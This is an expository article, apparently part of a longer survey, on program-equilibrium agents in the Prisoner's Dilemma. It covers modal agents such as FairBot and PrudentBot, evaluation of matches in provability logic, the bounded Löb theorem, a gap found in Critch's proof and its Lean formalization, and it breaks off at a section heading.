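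Every letter of φ must lie inside a box, so X may depend on what PA proves about Z's actions, but not directly on the actions. An agent of rank 0 considers only how its opponent treats it. CooperateBot, DefectBot and FairBot have rank 0, and their formulas are a tautology, ⊥ and □Z(X) respectively. PrudentBot has rank 1 because it also considers how its opponent treats DefectBot. An agent may consider how its opponent treats other agents only if those agents have lower rank. This restriction rules out an infinite regress of agents that refer to one another, and Barasz and colleagues compare it to Bertrand Russell's theory of types.

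No ordinary program can carry out these checks in full, because a search through all PA proofs never ends if no proof exists. *Modal combat*, an introduction to these agents on LessWrong, therefore gives each player a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can determine whether a computation ever ends.

Modal agents respond only to their opponents' behaviour. If PA proves, for each possible opponent, that Y and Z act alike against it, then every modal agent treats Y and Z alike, because PA can replace statements about Y's actions with the equivalent statements about Z's inside the agent's formula. CliqueBot is not a modal agent, because it treats an exact copy of itself differently from an equivalent program with different code.

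JustBot, which cooperates with X if PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot, shows how much this restriction matters. It acts like FairBot against every opponent but has different source code. A program that cooperates only with FairBot's exact code can exploit JustBot, because PA proves that the program cooperates with FairBot, so JustBot cooperates while the program defects. No modal agent can do this, since it would have to treat JustBot and FairBot differently despite their identical behavior.

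Barasz and colleagues had hoped to avoid references to other agents, which they found "a bit clunky", but proved that rank 0 is not enough. If a rank-0 agent X cooperates with FairBot and FairBot cooperates in return, X must cooperate with CooperateBot too. The proof is short:

1. PA ⊢ X(FB), because FairBot cooperates only if PA proves this.
2. PA ⊢ FB(X), because PA can verify the proof in step 1 and so knows what FairBot does.
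3. PA ⊢ X(FB) ↔ φ(FB(X)) and PA ⊢ X(CB) ↔ φ(CB(X)), where φ is X's formula.
4. PA proves both FB(X) and CB(X), so it proves that φ has the same value in the two cases, and therefore PA ⊢ X(CB).

A rank-0 agent cannot determine whether an opponent that provably cooperates does so because it checked the agent or would have cooperated anyway. PrudentBot can, by considering how the opponent plays against DefectBot.

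*Is there only one FairBot?*, an online discussion, shows that several rank-0 agents resemble FairBot. Let Q be the sentence that the opponent cooperates. If the agent's formula has no box inside another box, its action depends only on □Q, □¬Q and □⊥. An unexploitable agent must defect if PA is consistent and does not prove Q, which leaves only four formulas: ⊥, □⊥, □Q ∧ ¬□⊥ and □Q. Of these, only □Q, which is FairBot, cooperates with itself. Nested boxes allow others, such as the agent that cooperates exactly when □□Q holds. This agent is also unexploitable if PA is sound, and it cooperates with itself by Löb's theorem. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot but defects against this agent.

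### Why a match has only one outcome

When two agents each base their action on the other's, their definitions may not determine what happens. If each copies the other's action, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both consistent with the definitions, and if one copies while the other does the opposite, no outcome is. Wiebe van der Hoek, Cees Witteveen and Michael Wooldridge had earlier studied strategies that respond to each other's outputs, and Barasz and colleagues object that this approach yields several solutions or none in many interesting cases.

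A match between two modal agents always has exactly one solution. Inserting the second agent's formula into the first agent's gives an equation S ↔ φ(S), where S is the sentence "the first agent cooperates" and φ contains S only inside boxes. (Any matches against agents of lower rank are solved first, so their solutions are known.) Suppose S and T both satisfy the equation, and let E be the sentence S ↔ T.

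1. PA ⊢ □E → (φ(S) ↔ φ(T)). If S and T are provably equivalent, PA can exchange them inside any box, using D3 where boxes are nested.
2. PA ⊢ □E → E, because S is equivalent to φ(S) and T to φ(T).
3. PA ⊢ E, by Löb's theorem.

Löb's theorem thus settles every match between modal agents, not only FairBot's match against itself. The paper derives the solution's uniqueness from a theorem of GL in Per Lindström's introduction to provability logic. Another theorem there guarantees that a solution exists and that it is a formula built only from ⊥, the connectives and boxes. For example, PrudentBot's cooperation with CooperateBot is equivalent to □□⊥, which means that PA+1 is inconsistent. The outcome depends only on the two agents' modal formulas, so a program can compute it without handling their source code.

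### Evaluating a match world by world

Logicians interpret GL using numbered "worlds", each of which assigns true or false to every formula. A world can "see" certain others, and □φ is true at a world if φ is true at every world it sees. Calculating the outcome of a match between modal agents requires only a single chain of worlds.

1. List the actions to be found, including those in matches against the lower-rank agents that either player consults.
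2. Number the worlds 0, 1, 2 and so on, and let each world see all lower-numbered worlds and no others.
3. Evaluate every formula at world 0. All boxed formulas are true there, because world 0 sees no world at which they could fail.
4. Evaluate the formulas at world 1, then at world 2, and continue upward. An agent's action at each world depends only on lower worlds, because every letter in its formula lies inside a box.
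5. Stop when two consecutive worlds agree about every boxed formula. The agents' actions there are the outcome of the match.

The calculation always ends. If a boxed formula is false at some world, it is false at all higher worlds, because the same counterexample is accessible from them. Each boxed formula therefore changes its value at most once. The values of the boxed formulas at one world also determine their values at the next, so if none changes from one world to the next, none will change later. With B boxed formulas, the values are constant from world B at the latest.

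The table shows PrudentBot's three matches and the two matches against DefectBot that they depend on. The formula □⊥ is true only at world 0, and □□⊥ only at worlds 0 and 1.

| Action | Equivalent to | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 and above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot against DefectBot | □⊥ | C | D | D | D |
| PrudentBot against DefectBot | □⊥ | C | D | D | D |
| PrudentBot against CooperateBot | □□⊥ | C | C | D | D |
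| PrudentBot against FairBot | □FB(PB) | C | C | C | C |
| FairBot against PrudentBot | □PB(FB) | C | C | C | C |
| PrudentBot against PrudentBot | □PB(PB) | C | C | C | C |

CooperateBot always passes the cooperation check, so PrudentBot's action depends on the DefectBot check, □(¬□⊥ → ¬CB(DB)). CooperateBot cooperates with DefectBot at every world, so the implication is true only at world 0, where ¬□⊥ is false. The box is true at a world exactly when the implication is true at every lower-numbered world. PrudentBot therefore cooperates at worlds 0 and 1 and defects from world 2 onward. A program that stopped as soon as PrudentBot's action repeated would wrongly report cooperation.

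Against FairBot, the implication is ¬□⊥ → ¬FB(DB). It is true at world 0 because ¬□⊥ is false there, and at every higher world because FairBot defects against DefectBot there. The DefectBot check therefore always succeeds, so each agent cooperates at a world if the other cooperates at all lower worlds. Both cooperate at world 0, so both cooperate at world 1, and so on. By the same reasoning, two PrudentBots cooperate with each other.

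The same method shows that PrudentBot and FairBot end up defecting against each other if PrudentBot makes its DefectBot check in PA. The check is then □¬FB(DB). FairBot cooperates with DefectBot at world 0, so the check fails and the altered PrudentBot defects from world 1 onward. FairBot cooperates only if PrudentBot cooperates at all lower worlds, so it defects from world 2 onward.

Barasz and colleagues remark that running the DefectBot check in a much stronger theory PA+n would let PrudentBot cooperate with more agents without making it less safe. One such agent has the formula □□Q and cooperates with DefectBot at worlds 0 and 1. The check in PA+1 excludes only world 0, so world 1 makes it fail, and PrudentBot defects from world 2 onward. A check in PA+2 excludes both worlds, and the two agents then cooperate at every world. The stronger PrudentBot still defects against CooperateBot,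 but only from world 3 onward.

### From the worlds to PA

Two theorems connect these calculations to arithmetic. If a formula without propositional letters is true at every world in the chain, GL proves it, and if GL proves it, so does PA.

The first of these facts comes from the standard completeness theorem for GL, which concerns finite collections of worlds where seeing is transitive and no world sees itself. The height of a world is the length of the longest path down from it. A world of height n sees worlds of every smaller height and none of height n or more. Formulas without letters can't distinguish two worlds of the same height, so every world of height n agrees with world n in the chain on these formulas. The second fact is the arithmetical soundness of GL.

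The formula □ᵏ⊥, which is ⊥ with k boxes in front of it, is true exactly at the worlds below k. If an action settles at world k, the implication from ¬□ᵏ⊥ to the settled action is true at every world, so PA proves the implication and PA+k proves the action itself. According to the table, PA proves that PrudentBot and FairBot cooperate, PA+1 proves that PrudentBot defects against DefectBot, and PA+2 proves that it defects against CooperateBot. These results agree with the paper's proofs.

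To accept a solver's answer as a fact about the agents, a reader has to trust the following:

- The formulas entered into the program describe the intended agents. Anyone who leaves out "¬□⊥ →" when entering PrudentBot gets a correct answer about a different agent, one that defects against itself.
- The program evaluates boxes correctly, uses the right values for matches of lower rank and does not stop too early.
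- The compiler and the computer work as they should.
- GL proves every formula without letters that is true throughout the chain.
- PA proves every arithmetical version of a theorem of GL, which requires the derivability conditions to hold for PA's provability predicate.
- Arithmetical formulas that satisfy the agents' definitions exist, and PA proves the equivalences that define them.
- The consistency statements that PA+k adds to PA are true.

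The mathematical items on this list are standard, and Saitou and Noguchi have checked the derivability conditions for PA in Lean. A mistake in the input is probably the greater risk. A proof assistant does not remove that risk, because someone still has to check that the formal definition of PrudentBot matches the intended one.

### The solver programs

Barasz and Herreshoff's program computes the solutions from the worlds semantics of GL, and they published it in a repository called "provability". *Modal combat* presents neither tests of the program nor a proof that its code is correct, and nothing formally connects the program's output to PA. The paper also points out a quick way to evaluate a match between modal agents.

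The program is still a useful check on the paper's proofs, because a mistake in an argument that uses Löb's theorem and a bug in a program that evaluates truth values are unlikely to produce the same wrong answer. But the two methods are not fully independent, since the same group chose the formulas for both and relied on the same theorems to get from GL to PA. For PrudentBot's main matches, a reader can also repeat the calculation by hand, as in the table. The program is more useful for complicated agents, where hand calculation is error-prone, but there a reader also depends more on its code.

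Marco Maggesi and Cosimo Perini Brogi have already proved GL's completeness theorem in the proof assistant HOL Light and built a prover for GL whose positive answers are theorems accepted by HOL Light's kernel. The prover could handle PrudentBot's matches if someone entered the agents' definitions as assumptions, but apparently nobody has published such a run. Its answers would be about GL, so the step from GL to PA would still need to be checked.

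That step is easier in Lean, where *Foundation* contains PA and its provability predicate. The same project, FormalizedFormalLogic, maintains a separate Lean 4 package on provability logics, *ProvabilityLogic*, last updated in July 2026. Someone could use the two packages to verify the world-by-world algorithm once, and each run would then establish a theorem about PA.

### Berns's Lean library

The closest thing to a machine-checked version of the 2014 paper is ModalAgents, part of A. M. Berns's Lean 4 library "Formalized Agent Foundations", released in 2026. Duclaux and colleagues, whose own Lean development concerns agents with limited proof searches, describe ModalAgents as the closest earlier work to theirs. They say it mechanizes the modal agents of Barasz and colleagues with unbounded provability. ModalAgents has no measure of proof length and no evaluator, the component that determines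 what each program does when it runs in Duclaux and colleagues' development.

So Berns has brought modal agents into a proof assistant, but this description does not specify which agents the library defines or which theorems about them, including match outcomes, it proves. It also leaves unclear whether the box is an operator of GL, an abstract operator with assumed properties, or PA's own provability predicate.

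How much has been verified depends on which box the proof uses. If Berns proves inside GL that PrudentBot cooperates with itself, a reader still has to add that GL is arithmetically sound and that PrudentBot can be written as an arithmetical formula. A proof with an abstract box checks the theorem only conditionally. To check it unconditionally, the library must use PA's own provability predicate and define PrudentBot as a formula of PA.

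The unconditional version for PrudentBot is not much harder than the one for FairBot. PrudentBot's definition uses PA+1 only through the implication from ¬□⊥, so the proof doesn't need a second theory or a second encoding of proofs. Besides Löb's theorem, it needs one more use of the diagonal lemma and the five steps above.

### Results about all agents

A solver handles one match at a time, so it cannot prove the paper's general theorems, which include PrudentBot's unexploitability, the uniqueness of outcomes, modal agents' responding only to behaviour, and the theorem about rank-0 agents. Duclaux and colleagues do not attribute any of these to ModalAgents, so on the published evidence they have been proved only on paper. The proofs are short and use only standard facts about GL and PA, except the proof of unexploitability, which requires PA to be sound.

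The paper's optimality results have also been proved only by hand. Barasz and colleagues asked whether PrudentBot, or any other agent, is in some sense the best. No agent can do best against every opponent, since for any agent X there is an opponent that cooperates with every agent except X. A similar problem remains when the opponents are restricted to modal agents. If two modal agents X and Y act differently against some modal agent, then there is a modal agent that cooperates with X and defects against Y.

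The paper states this without a full proof, but one is easy to construct. Suppose that X cooperates with W and Y defects against W. Choose k large enough for PA+k to prove both facts, and let Z cooperate with an opponent if PA+k proves that the opponent cooperates with W. Then Z cooperates with X and defects against Y. If instead X defects against W and Y cooperates with W, let Z cooperate if PA+k proves that the opponent defects against W. The paper gives the example of TrollBot, which cooperates with agents that provably cooperate with DefectBot. Barasz and colleagues do not expect such agents to arise naturally, and consider PrudentBot "good enough" against the modal agents one might actually meet.

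Another obstacle is that each modal agent can look only a limited distance up the chain of worlds. For each number K there is an agent WaitFairBot_K, with the definition

WaitFairBot_K(X) ↔ ¬□ᴷ⁺¹⊥ ∧ □(¬□ᴷ⊥ → X(WaitFairBot_K)).

WaitFairBot_K defects at worlds 0 to K whatever its opponent does. At each higher world, it cooperates if the opponent has cooperated at every lower world from K onward. Barasz and colleagues claim that a modal agent that defects against DefectBot cannot achieve mutual cooperation with WaitFairBot_K if K is large enough. They left out the proof because it "ballooned this section out of proportion", and give only a sketch in a footnote.

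The world-by-world method gives a short argument. Let X be a modal agent whose defection against DefectBot settles at world n, and let K be at least n. Below world K, WaitFairBot_K defects against everyone, as DefectBot does. X's action at world K depends only on lower worlds, so X defects there. Every world above K sees this defection, so WaitFairBot_K defects at all of them. It therefore acts like DefectBot against X at every world, and both agents defect.

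An agent that cooperates when PA+j proves that its opponent cooperates achieves mutual cooperation with WaitFairBot_K exactly when K is less than j, so a stronger theory allows mutual cooperation at higher values of K. A solver can confirm this for any particular j and K, but the claim about every modal agent needs a general proof.

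## The parametric bounded Löb theorem

A search through every proof in PA may never end, so a program meant to be run has to stop searching at some point. Bounded FairBot, written FairBot_k, checks every proof of at most k symbols and defects if none of them shows that its opponent cooperates. The search ends because only finitely many proofs are that short, but the number of candidates grows exponentially with k.

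Critch (2016) proved that two copies of FairBot_k cooperate if k is large enough, and a journal version appeared in 2019. The proof relied on assumptions about how efficiently a proof system can handle proofs about itself, and it had a gap that became known only in July 2026. In November 2026 Duclaux and colleagues presented a Lean proof for one particular system, including proofs of all the assumptions it needs.

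### Why a length limit matters

From here on, S is the proof system the agents search. ⊢ φ means that S proves φ, and ⊢_k φ means that S proves φ in at most k symbols. The sentence □_k φ expresses ⊢_k φ inside S. Logarithms are base 2.

FairBot_k cooperates with its copy only if it finds a proof of at most k symbols that the copy will cooperate. Such a proof apparently has to describe a successful search through all proofs of up to k symbols, including itself, and it is hard to see how it could do this within k symbols. Proof length also matters in Löb's derivability conditions. Combining two proofs by D2 gives a longer proof, and under D3, S has to verify a given proof, which usually takes more symbols than the proof itself. Löb's argument ends by applying the starting assumption to the result derived from it, which works only if the lengths have stayed within the limit.

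The most obvious bounded version of the theorem, which replaces □ with □_k for some fixed k, is false. S proves □_k φ → φ for every sentence φ. If φ has a proof of at most k symbols, S proves φ and therefore the implication. If it has no such proof, S can check every candidate proof and prove ¬□_k φ, which also gives the implication. When φ is a contradiction, S thus proves its own consistency up to length k without proving a contradiction.

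These proofs are long, however. *On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Nondeterministic Complexity and Related Classes* (2026) reviews results of Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák on the shortest proof that no contradiction has a proof of at most k symbols. This shortest proof has length at most polynomial in k and at least k^ε, for some fixed ε > 0. If a single proof covered every k, substituting a particular k, written in binary, would add only about log k symbols. For large k the result would be shorter than k^ε, so no such single proof can exist. This gives another way to derive the second incompleteness theorem.

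Löb's theorem still holds when proof length is limited if a single proof establishes its assumption for all k. This version is called "parametric" because k is a variable inside S.

### Critch's theorem

Let p[k] be a formula with one free variable k. The theorem uses two functions on the natural numbers. The *proof-expansion function* e measures the cost of verification: if φ has a proof of a symbols, S can prove □_a φ in at most e(a) symbols. The other function, f, is computable and sets the length limit for each k. It has to grow fast enough, which in essence means that for every constant C, f(k) exceeds e(C log k) once k is large. In this notation, Critch's theorem is:

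If ⊢ ∀k (□_{f(k)} p[k] → p[k]), then there is a number k̂ such that ⊢ ∀k > k̂ p[k].

If f(k) = k and p[k] is a contradiction for every k, the assumption amounts to a proof in S that S is consistent, and the conclusion is that S proves a contradiction. The second incompleteness theorem is therefore a special case of this theorem, as it is of Löb's original.

Later work mostly uses a simpler form with f(k) = k. Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell gave it in a 2022 paper, and Duclaux and colleagues state it as follows:

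If ⊢ ∀k > k₁ (□_k p[k] → p[k]) for some number k₁, then there is a number k₂ such that ⊢_k p[k] for every k > k₂.

The conclusion now includes a length. S proves p[k], and the proof fits within the very limit k that the assumption mentions.

The threshold k̂ is an ordinary number, because the words "there is a number k̂" stand outside ⊢ and so make a claim in ordinary mathematics. S's proof writes k̂ out as a numeral. Stevens (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Version of Löb's Theorem*, raised an early objection by interpreting the whole theorem, including those words, inside a non-standard model of PA. No first-order theory can exclude such models, which contain "numbers" larger than every ordinary number. If k̂ were one of these, the theorem would not apply to any k that a real agent could use. The objection would hold if S proved only that some threshold exists and S were not sound.

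### The proof and its costs

The proof follows Löb's argument while tracking proof lengths. It needs an intermediate limit g(k) that eventually exceeds every constant multiple of log k, but grows slowly enough that e(g(k)) and some smaller terms stay below f(k). If e is a polynomial and f(k) = k, then g(k) = (log k)² works. The constants c and c′ below depend on p but not on k.

1. ⊢ ∀k (G[k] ↔ (□_{g(k)} G[k] → p[k])), by a version of the diagonal lemma for formulas with a parameter. *S has to be able to express g, which is a computable function.*
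2. ⊢ ∀k □_{c log k} (G[k] → (□_{g(k)} G[k] → p[k])). Step 1 has one proof for all k, and S knows how to specialize it. *Numerals have to be short, with about log k symbols for the number k.*
3. ⊢ ∀k (□_{g(k)} G[k] → □_{a(k)} (□_{g(k)} G[k] → p[k])), where a(k) is roughly g(k) + c log k. *Combining two proofs has to cost little more than their total length.*
4. ⊢ ∀k (□_{g(k)} G[k] → □_{e(g(k))} □_{g(k)} G[k]). *This is bounded inner necessitation: S has to know that it can verify its own proofs, and at what cost.*
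5. ⊢ ∀k (□_{g(k)} G[k] → □_{b(k)} p[k]), where b(k) is roughly e(g(k)) + a(k), from steps 3 and 4.
6. ⊢ ∀k > k′ (□_{g(k)} G[k] → □_{f(k)} p[k]), for some k′ beyond which b(k) ≤ f(k). *The growth condition on f enters here.*
7. ⊢ ∀k > k′ (□_{g(k)} G[k] → p[k]), from step 6 and the assumption of the theorem.
8. ⊢ ∀k > k′ G[k], from steps 1 and 7.
9. ⊢ ∀k > k′ □_{c′ log k} G[k], because S can verify the proof of step 8 and then specialize it. *Short numerals are needed again.*
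10. ⊢ ∀k > k̂ □_{g(k)} G[k], for some k̂ ≥ k′ beyond which g(k) is at least c′ log k.
11. ⊢ ∀k > k̂ p[k], from steps 7 and 10.

The length of the proof in step 8 does not depend on k, and its instance for a particular k is longer only by the symbols needed to write k. A proof about FairBot_k's search through proofs of up to k symbols can therefore be only about log k symbols long, since it does not need to list what the search will examine, and this removes the apparent circularity.

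The simpler form follows by the same reasoning. If the proof in step 11 has N symbols, its instance for a given k has about N plus a constant multiple of log k symbols, which is less than k for all large enough k.

### Bounded FairBot against itself

Let p[k] be the sentence "FairBot_k cooperates with FairBot_k". If S has a proof of p[k] with at most k symbols, FairBot_k finds it and cooperates. This is clear from the program's definition, in which k appears only as a parameter, so S can prove it for all k at once:

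⊢ ∀k (□_k p[k] → p[k]).

The simpler form of the theorem gives ⊢_k p[k] for every k above some threshold. Each copy's search therefore succeeds, and both copies cooperate.

At small k, the two programs defect. In the Lean development, a proof is at least as long as the sentence it proves, and the sentence p[k] has to name both programs. If k is smaller than the length of that sentence, no proof of it is short enough.

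Like FairBot, FairBot_k is unexploitable for every k if its proof system is sound. Two copies with a large k therefore form a program equilibrium, because a player who switches to another program cannot get the exploiter's payoff, which is the only one better than the payoff for mutual cooperation. FairBot_k always halts, unlike the formulas in the unbounded theorem, so the bounded theorem gives the result for a program that could be run, at least in principle.

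Critch also proved a result about agents he calls G-fair. Such an agent cooperates whenever S has a proof of at most m + G(ℓ) symbols that the opponent will cooperate, where m is the agent's own parameter, ℓ is the length of the opponent's source code, and G is an increasing function. If G grows fast enough, any two G-fair agents cooperate with each other once both their parameters are large enough, even if different people wrote them and chose different parameters.

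Without the extra allowance G(ℓ), the claim would be false. An agent with parameter m could meet one whose parameter n is far greater than 2^m. Writing n down would take more than m symbols, so no proof about this opponent would fit into m symbols. The more general f is also useful here. Let p[k] mean that all pairs of such agents with parameters above k cooperate. To use a proof of p[k], an agent needs a proof of the instance for its own match, which is slightly longer. A limit such as f(k) = k/2 leaves room for the extra symbols.

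### The gap in the published proof

Levine maintains a list of open problems in the mathematics of AI safety and had GPT 5.6 Sol, a language model from OpenAI, audit it. While checking a problem about bounded Löb theorems, the model found a gap in the published proof of Critch's theorem and proposed a repair. Critch corrected the theorem's hypothesis in a post on X on 28 July 2026. Levine does not describe the gap, but he writes that anyone who wants an explicit threshold for cooperation must first establish "the internal domination" that the theorem requires and then use "the repaired cooperation argument".

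This probably refers to the inequalities in steps 6 and 10. Both steps are inside ⊢, so S has to prove that f(k) exceeds b(k) for large k. The growth condition above is only about the functions' actual values, not what S can prove about them.

Without the stronger condition, the theorem is false. Let p[k] be the sentence "no number up to k encodes a proof of a contradiction in S". Define f(k) to be k if p[k] holds, and 0 otherwise. If S is consistent, then f(k) = k for every k, so f grows fast enough. S also proves □_{f(k)} p[k] → p[k] for all k at once, because either p[k] holds and there is nothing to prove, or f(k) is 0 and no proof has 0 symbols. By the theorem, S would then prove p[k] for all k above some k̂. S would thereby prove its own consistency, which it cannot do.

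If the theorem requires S itself to prove the growth condition, the example no longer applies, because S cannot rule out that f drops to 0. The correction has little effect on FairBot_k, because its limit is k itself, with no such conditional definition, and PA easily proves that k eventually exceeds any fixed power of log k. One still needs a bound on e that S can prove, and neither the preprint nor the journal version establishes one for a specific system.

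### The system S in Lean

Duclaux and colleagues call FairBot_k "DupocBot", short for "Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation". They replace the unspecified extension of PA in the 2022 paper with a concrete system, also called S. It extends PA with two constants, one for each action, and an axiom that the constants denote 0 and 1, in one order or the other. They leave the order open so that cooperation and defection are interchangeable in proofs, and they use this symmetry to settle one of the harder matches. The bounded Löb theorem does not depend on the symmetry in any essential way.

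Proofs in S are derivations in the sequent calculus of *Foundation*, the Lean library by Saitou and Noguchi. A derivation is a tree. Each node carries a finite set of formulas, read as the claim that at least one of them holds, and each edge is a step by one of the rules. The length of a derivation d is

|d| = Σ (1 + |Γₙ|) + Σ |t|.

The first sum is over all nodes n, and |Γₙ| is the number of symbols in the formulas at that node. A node with two formulas of ten symbols each contributes 21. The second sum is over all steps that infer "there is an x with this property" from a particular example t, and it adds the length of t. A formula that passes unchanged through fifty nodes is counted fifty times, so values of k in this system are not comparable with those in a system that counts differently.

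Only finitely many derivations have length at most k, and the authors prove an explicit bound B(k) on the code numbers of these derivations. They can therefore define □_k φ as the statement that some d below B(k) encodes a proof of φ of length at most k, which can be checked by a finite search. Stevens describes k as a limit on the number of lines, but a line can contain a formula of any length, so a limit on lines alone would not make the search finite.

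The programs are written in a small language defined in Lean, and an evaluator determines what each program does against another. When a program searches for a proof, the evaluator's result depends on whether a proof of length at most k exists. Lean never runs the search, which would take far too long, but it does check a proof of what the search would find.

### From a linear to a polynomial cost

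The 2022 paper lists four assumptions about the efficiency of S. The table compares them with what holds in the Lean development.

| Assumption | Where it enters | In the Lean development |
|---|---|---|
| S can express every computable function | Step 1, and the description of the agents | True because S extends PA |
| S can write the number k in about log k symbols | Steps 2 and 9 | True because S uses binary numerals |
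| S has a mechanism for abbreviating long expressions | The general accounting of lengths | Not used |
| S can verify a proof of ℓ symbols in a number of symbols proportional to ℓ | Steps 4 and 9 | Replaced by a theorem with a polynomial bound |

The last assumption is the hardest to prove. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if a sentence has a proof of at most ℓ symbols, then S has a proof of at most P(ℓ) symbols that such a proof exists, where P is a polynomial of degree 16. They also prove that this implication is a theorem of S, as step 4 requires. They show that it holds in every model of S, uniformly in k, and then apply the completeness theorem of first-order logic.

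A bound of degree 16 is much weaker than a linear one, since doubling the length of a proof can multiply the work of verifying it by 65,536. It is still good enough, because the proofs verified in step 4 have at most g(k) symbols, far fewer than k. If g(k) = (log k)², the work is on the order of (log k)³², and k eventually exceeds any fixed power of log k. An exponential bound would be too weak, at least for this choice of g, because 2^((log k)²) = k^(log k), which grows faster than k.

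Most of the work went into this step. Saitou and Noguchi's proof of ordinary inner necessitation relies on the completeness theorem, which gives no information about the length of a derivation. The bounded version required controlling the size of the derivations with which S verifies its own proofs, and establishing the bound in a form that S can use.

### Size and authorship

The released source has about 159,000 lines of Lean and about 11,000 theorems and lemmas. Development took about two months.

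| Stage | Days with changes | Lines | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| S and the conditional theorem | 4 | 23,000 | The bounded Löb theorem and FairBot_k's cooperation with itself, assuming bounded inner necessitation |
| Bounded inner necessitation | 5 | 96,000 | A proof of that assumption |
| Matches between twelve agents | 8 | 20,000 | Outcomes of most pairs |
| Agents with partial information | 2 | 14,000 | Outcomes when programs know their opponents only partly |
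| Reading guide and audit | 5 | 6,000 | Reorganized code and a list of the axioms used |

After the first stage, both results were checked conditionally. Removing the condition took four times as many lines as everything before it, about 60 percent of the whole development, and both results are now checked unconditionally. The code contains no "sorry" and uses only Lean's three standard axioms. In September 2026, Levine described an earlier workshop version as a proof in a "bespoke proof calculus". The November version is about PA with two extra constants.

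The researchers designed the definitions, the statements and the architecture, but language-model agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus and Claude Fable wrote most of the Lean code. Duclaux and colleagues argue that this doesn't affect the proofs' validity, since the kernel checks every theorem. A reader still has to check the definitions, but doesn't need to read the 96,000 lines to verify the proofs.

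The authors identify ten definitions as their trusted base, in addition to Lean and *Foundation*:

- the language and axioms of S
- the length of a proof
- the bounded box □_k
- the encoding of programs as numbers
- the terms that name programs inside sentences
- the terms that name formulas inside a box
- the templates for the hypotheses that programs try to prove
- the sentence that a particular search looks for
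- the substitution that tells a simulated program who the players are
- the evaluator

Readers interested only in the bounded Löb theorem mainly need the first three definitions, since its statement mentions little else. The FairBot_k result depends on many of the others. For instance, if the definition of the sentence to be proved named the wrong opponent, Lean would accept a correct theorem about a different agent. A separate file, which the authors recommend reading first, restates all ten definitions for the ordinary natural numbers, and the compiler checks that these versions agree with the originals.

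S is also proved sound in Lean, which makes FairBot_k's unexploitability a checked theorem for every k.

### What is still specific to this system

The checked theorem covers one proof system and f(k) = k, whereas Critch's theorem covers any proof system that meets the efficiency assumptions and any f that grows fast enough. Set theory, or PA with a different way of writing proofs, would require a new bound on how many symbols verification takes, because the degree 16 is specific to this calculus and this way of counting symbols.

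The restriction to f(k) = k also limits the conclusions about agents. Two copies of FairBot_k have the same program and the same k, whereas Critch's theorem about G-fair agents allows differently written programs with different parameters. The Lean library contains many matches between different programs, but the programs share one value of k, and none gets a higher proof-length limit when its opponent's code is longer.

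In exchange, the Lean theorem no longer depends on the corrected hypothesis, because setting f(k) = k removes the general growth condition that could be misstated. Lean's kernel has also checked the inequalities that S must itself prove.

### The unknown threshold

Neither proof gives a value of k at which two copies of FairBot_k cooperate. In Lean, Duclaux and colleagues often rely on the completeness theorem, which guarantees a proof of some fixed length N but does not give the value of N. The threshold for k depends on such lengths, so they prove that it exists without computing it. The same is true even of FairBot_k's match against CooperateBot.

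A rough calculation suggests that the argument would give a very large threshold even if someone kept track of every constant. Suppose that verifying a proof of ℓ symbols takes exactly ℓ¹⁶ symbols, that g(k) = (log k)², and that nothing else adds to the length. Step 6 then requires (log k)³² to be less than k, which holds for good only once k exceeds 2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁷⁷. If verification took exactly ℓ symbols, the requirement would hold from k = 17 onward. A threshold exists with or without the linear assumption, but the assumption makes the estimate enormously smaller. The true threshold may be far lower than either proof would suggest, since there could be a shorter proof of cooperation that doesn't follow Löb's argument.

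Problem MAIS-01 in Levine's list calls for explicit numerical bounds. Its main question is about Löb's theorem with the ordinary, unlimited box. If S proves □P → P in at most k symbols, how many symbols might the shortest proof of P need, as a function of k and the length of P? Levine writes that a polynomial bound with explicit constants, for one standard system, would turn the argument "from a possibility theorem into a budget". The degree-16 result makes a polynomial bound for S plausible, though without explicit constants. In Löb's ten-step proof, the given proof of □P → P is used in step 7, and the only later step that could greatly increase the proof's length is step 9, where S verifies the proof built so far.

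Another part of the problem is to find an explicit k̂, in some specific system, above which two copies of FairBot_k cooperate. Levine suggests starting by choosing a weak system and two fully specified agents, running the bounded proof search, and recording the smallest k at which they cooperate. Repeating this for a family of agents would show whether the threshold seems to grow polynomially with the length of their descriptions.

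## Matches between agents with limited proof searches

When proof searches are unlimited, a solver can compute the outcome of any match between modal agents. Researchers have no comparable method for agents that stop searching after k symbols, so they have settled those matches one at a time. Work in Lean has confirmed the main outcomes they had proved by hand and disproved one they had stated without proof. Several matches remain undecided because their outcomes depend on an open question about the length of proofs.

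### Four agents and ten open problems

*Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) applies the bounded Löb theorem to four agents. One is FairBot_k, which the paper calls DUPOC. The other three are CUPOD ("Cooperate Unless Proof of Defection"), CIMCIC ("Cooperate If My Cooperation Implies Cooperation") and DIMCID ("Defect If My Cooperation Implies Defection").

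| Agent | Looks for a proof of at most k symbols that | If it finds one | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot_k | the opponent cooperates with it | cooperates | defects |
| CUPOD_k | the opponent defects against it | defects | cooperates |
| CIMCIC_k | if it cooperates, the opponent cooperates | cooperates | defects |
| DIMCID_k | if it cooperates, the opponent defects | defects | cooperates |

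CUPOD seems the most generous of the four. If its proof system is sound, it never defects against an opponent that cooperates with it. Yet two copies of CUPOD_k defect against each other when k is large, and the same argument shows that two copies of the more suspicious FairBot_k cooperate. Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty at their talks what two copies of FairBot_k would do, and around 95 percent predicted defection. Most of them expected the proof search to reach its limit because the proof would have to contain an endless regress of proofs about proofs.

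The limit can also determine the outcome of a match without self-reference. CUPOD with a limit of 10 characters cooperates with DefectBot because no proof that DefectBot defects is that short. With a limit of a billion characters, it finds such a proof and defects.

Critch and colleagues proved that, for large k, CIMCIC cooperates with its copy and with FairBot_k, and DIMCID and its copy defect against each other, as do DIMCID and CUPOD. They also listed ten open problems. Three are to find the outcome of a particular match: FairBot_k against CUPOD (Problem 3), CUPOD against CIMCIC (Problem 5) and FairBot_k against DIMCID (Problem 6). In each, one program's search might fail while the other cannot prove that it fails. Problem 9 is whether a bounded PrudentBot exists. Problems 7 and 8 are to develop a version of GL that tracks proof lengths and to extend Barasz and Herreshoff's solver to report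 how long a search each match requires. The other four concern a more direct proof of Löb's theorem, the evolution of populations that contain FairBot_k, an implementation that runs on an ordinary computer, and games with a third action.

### The first Lean formalization

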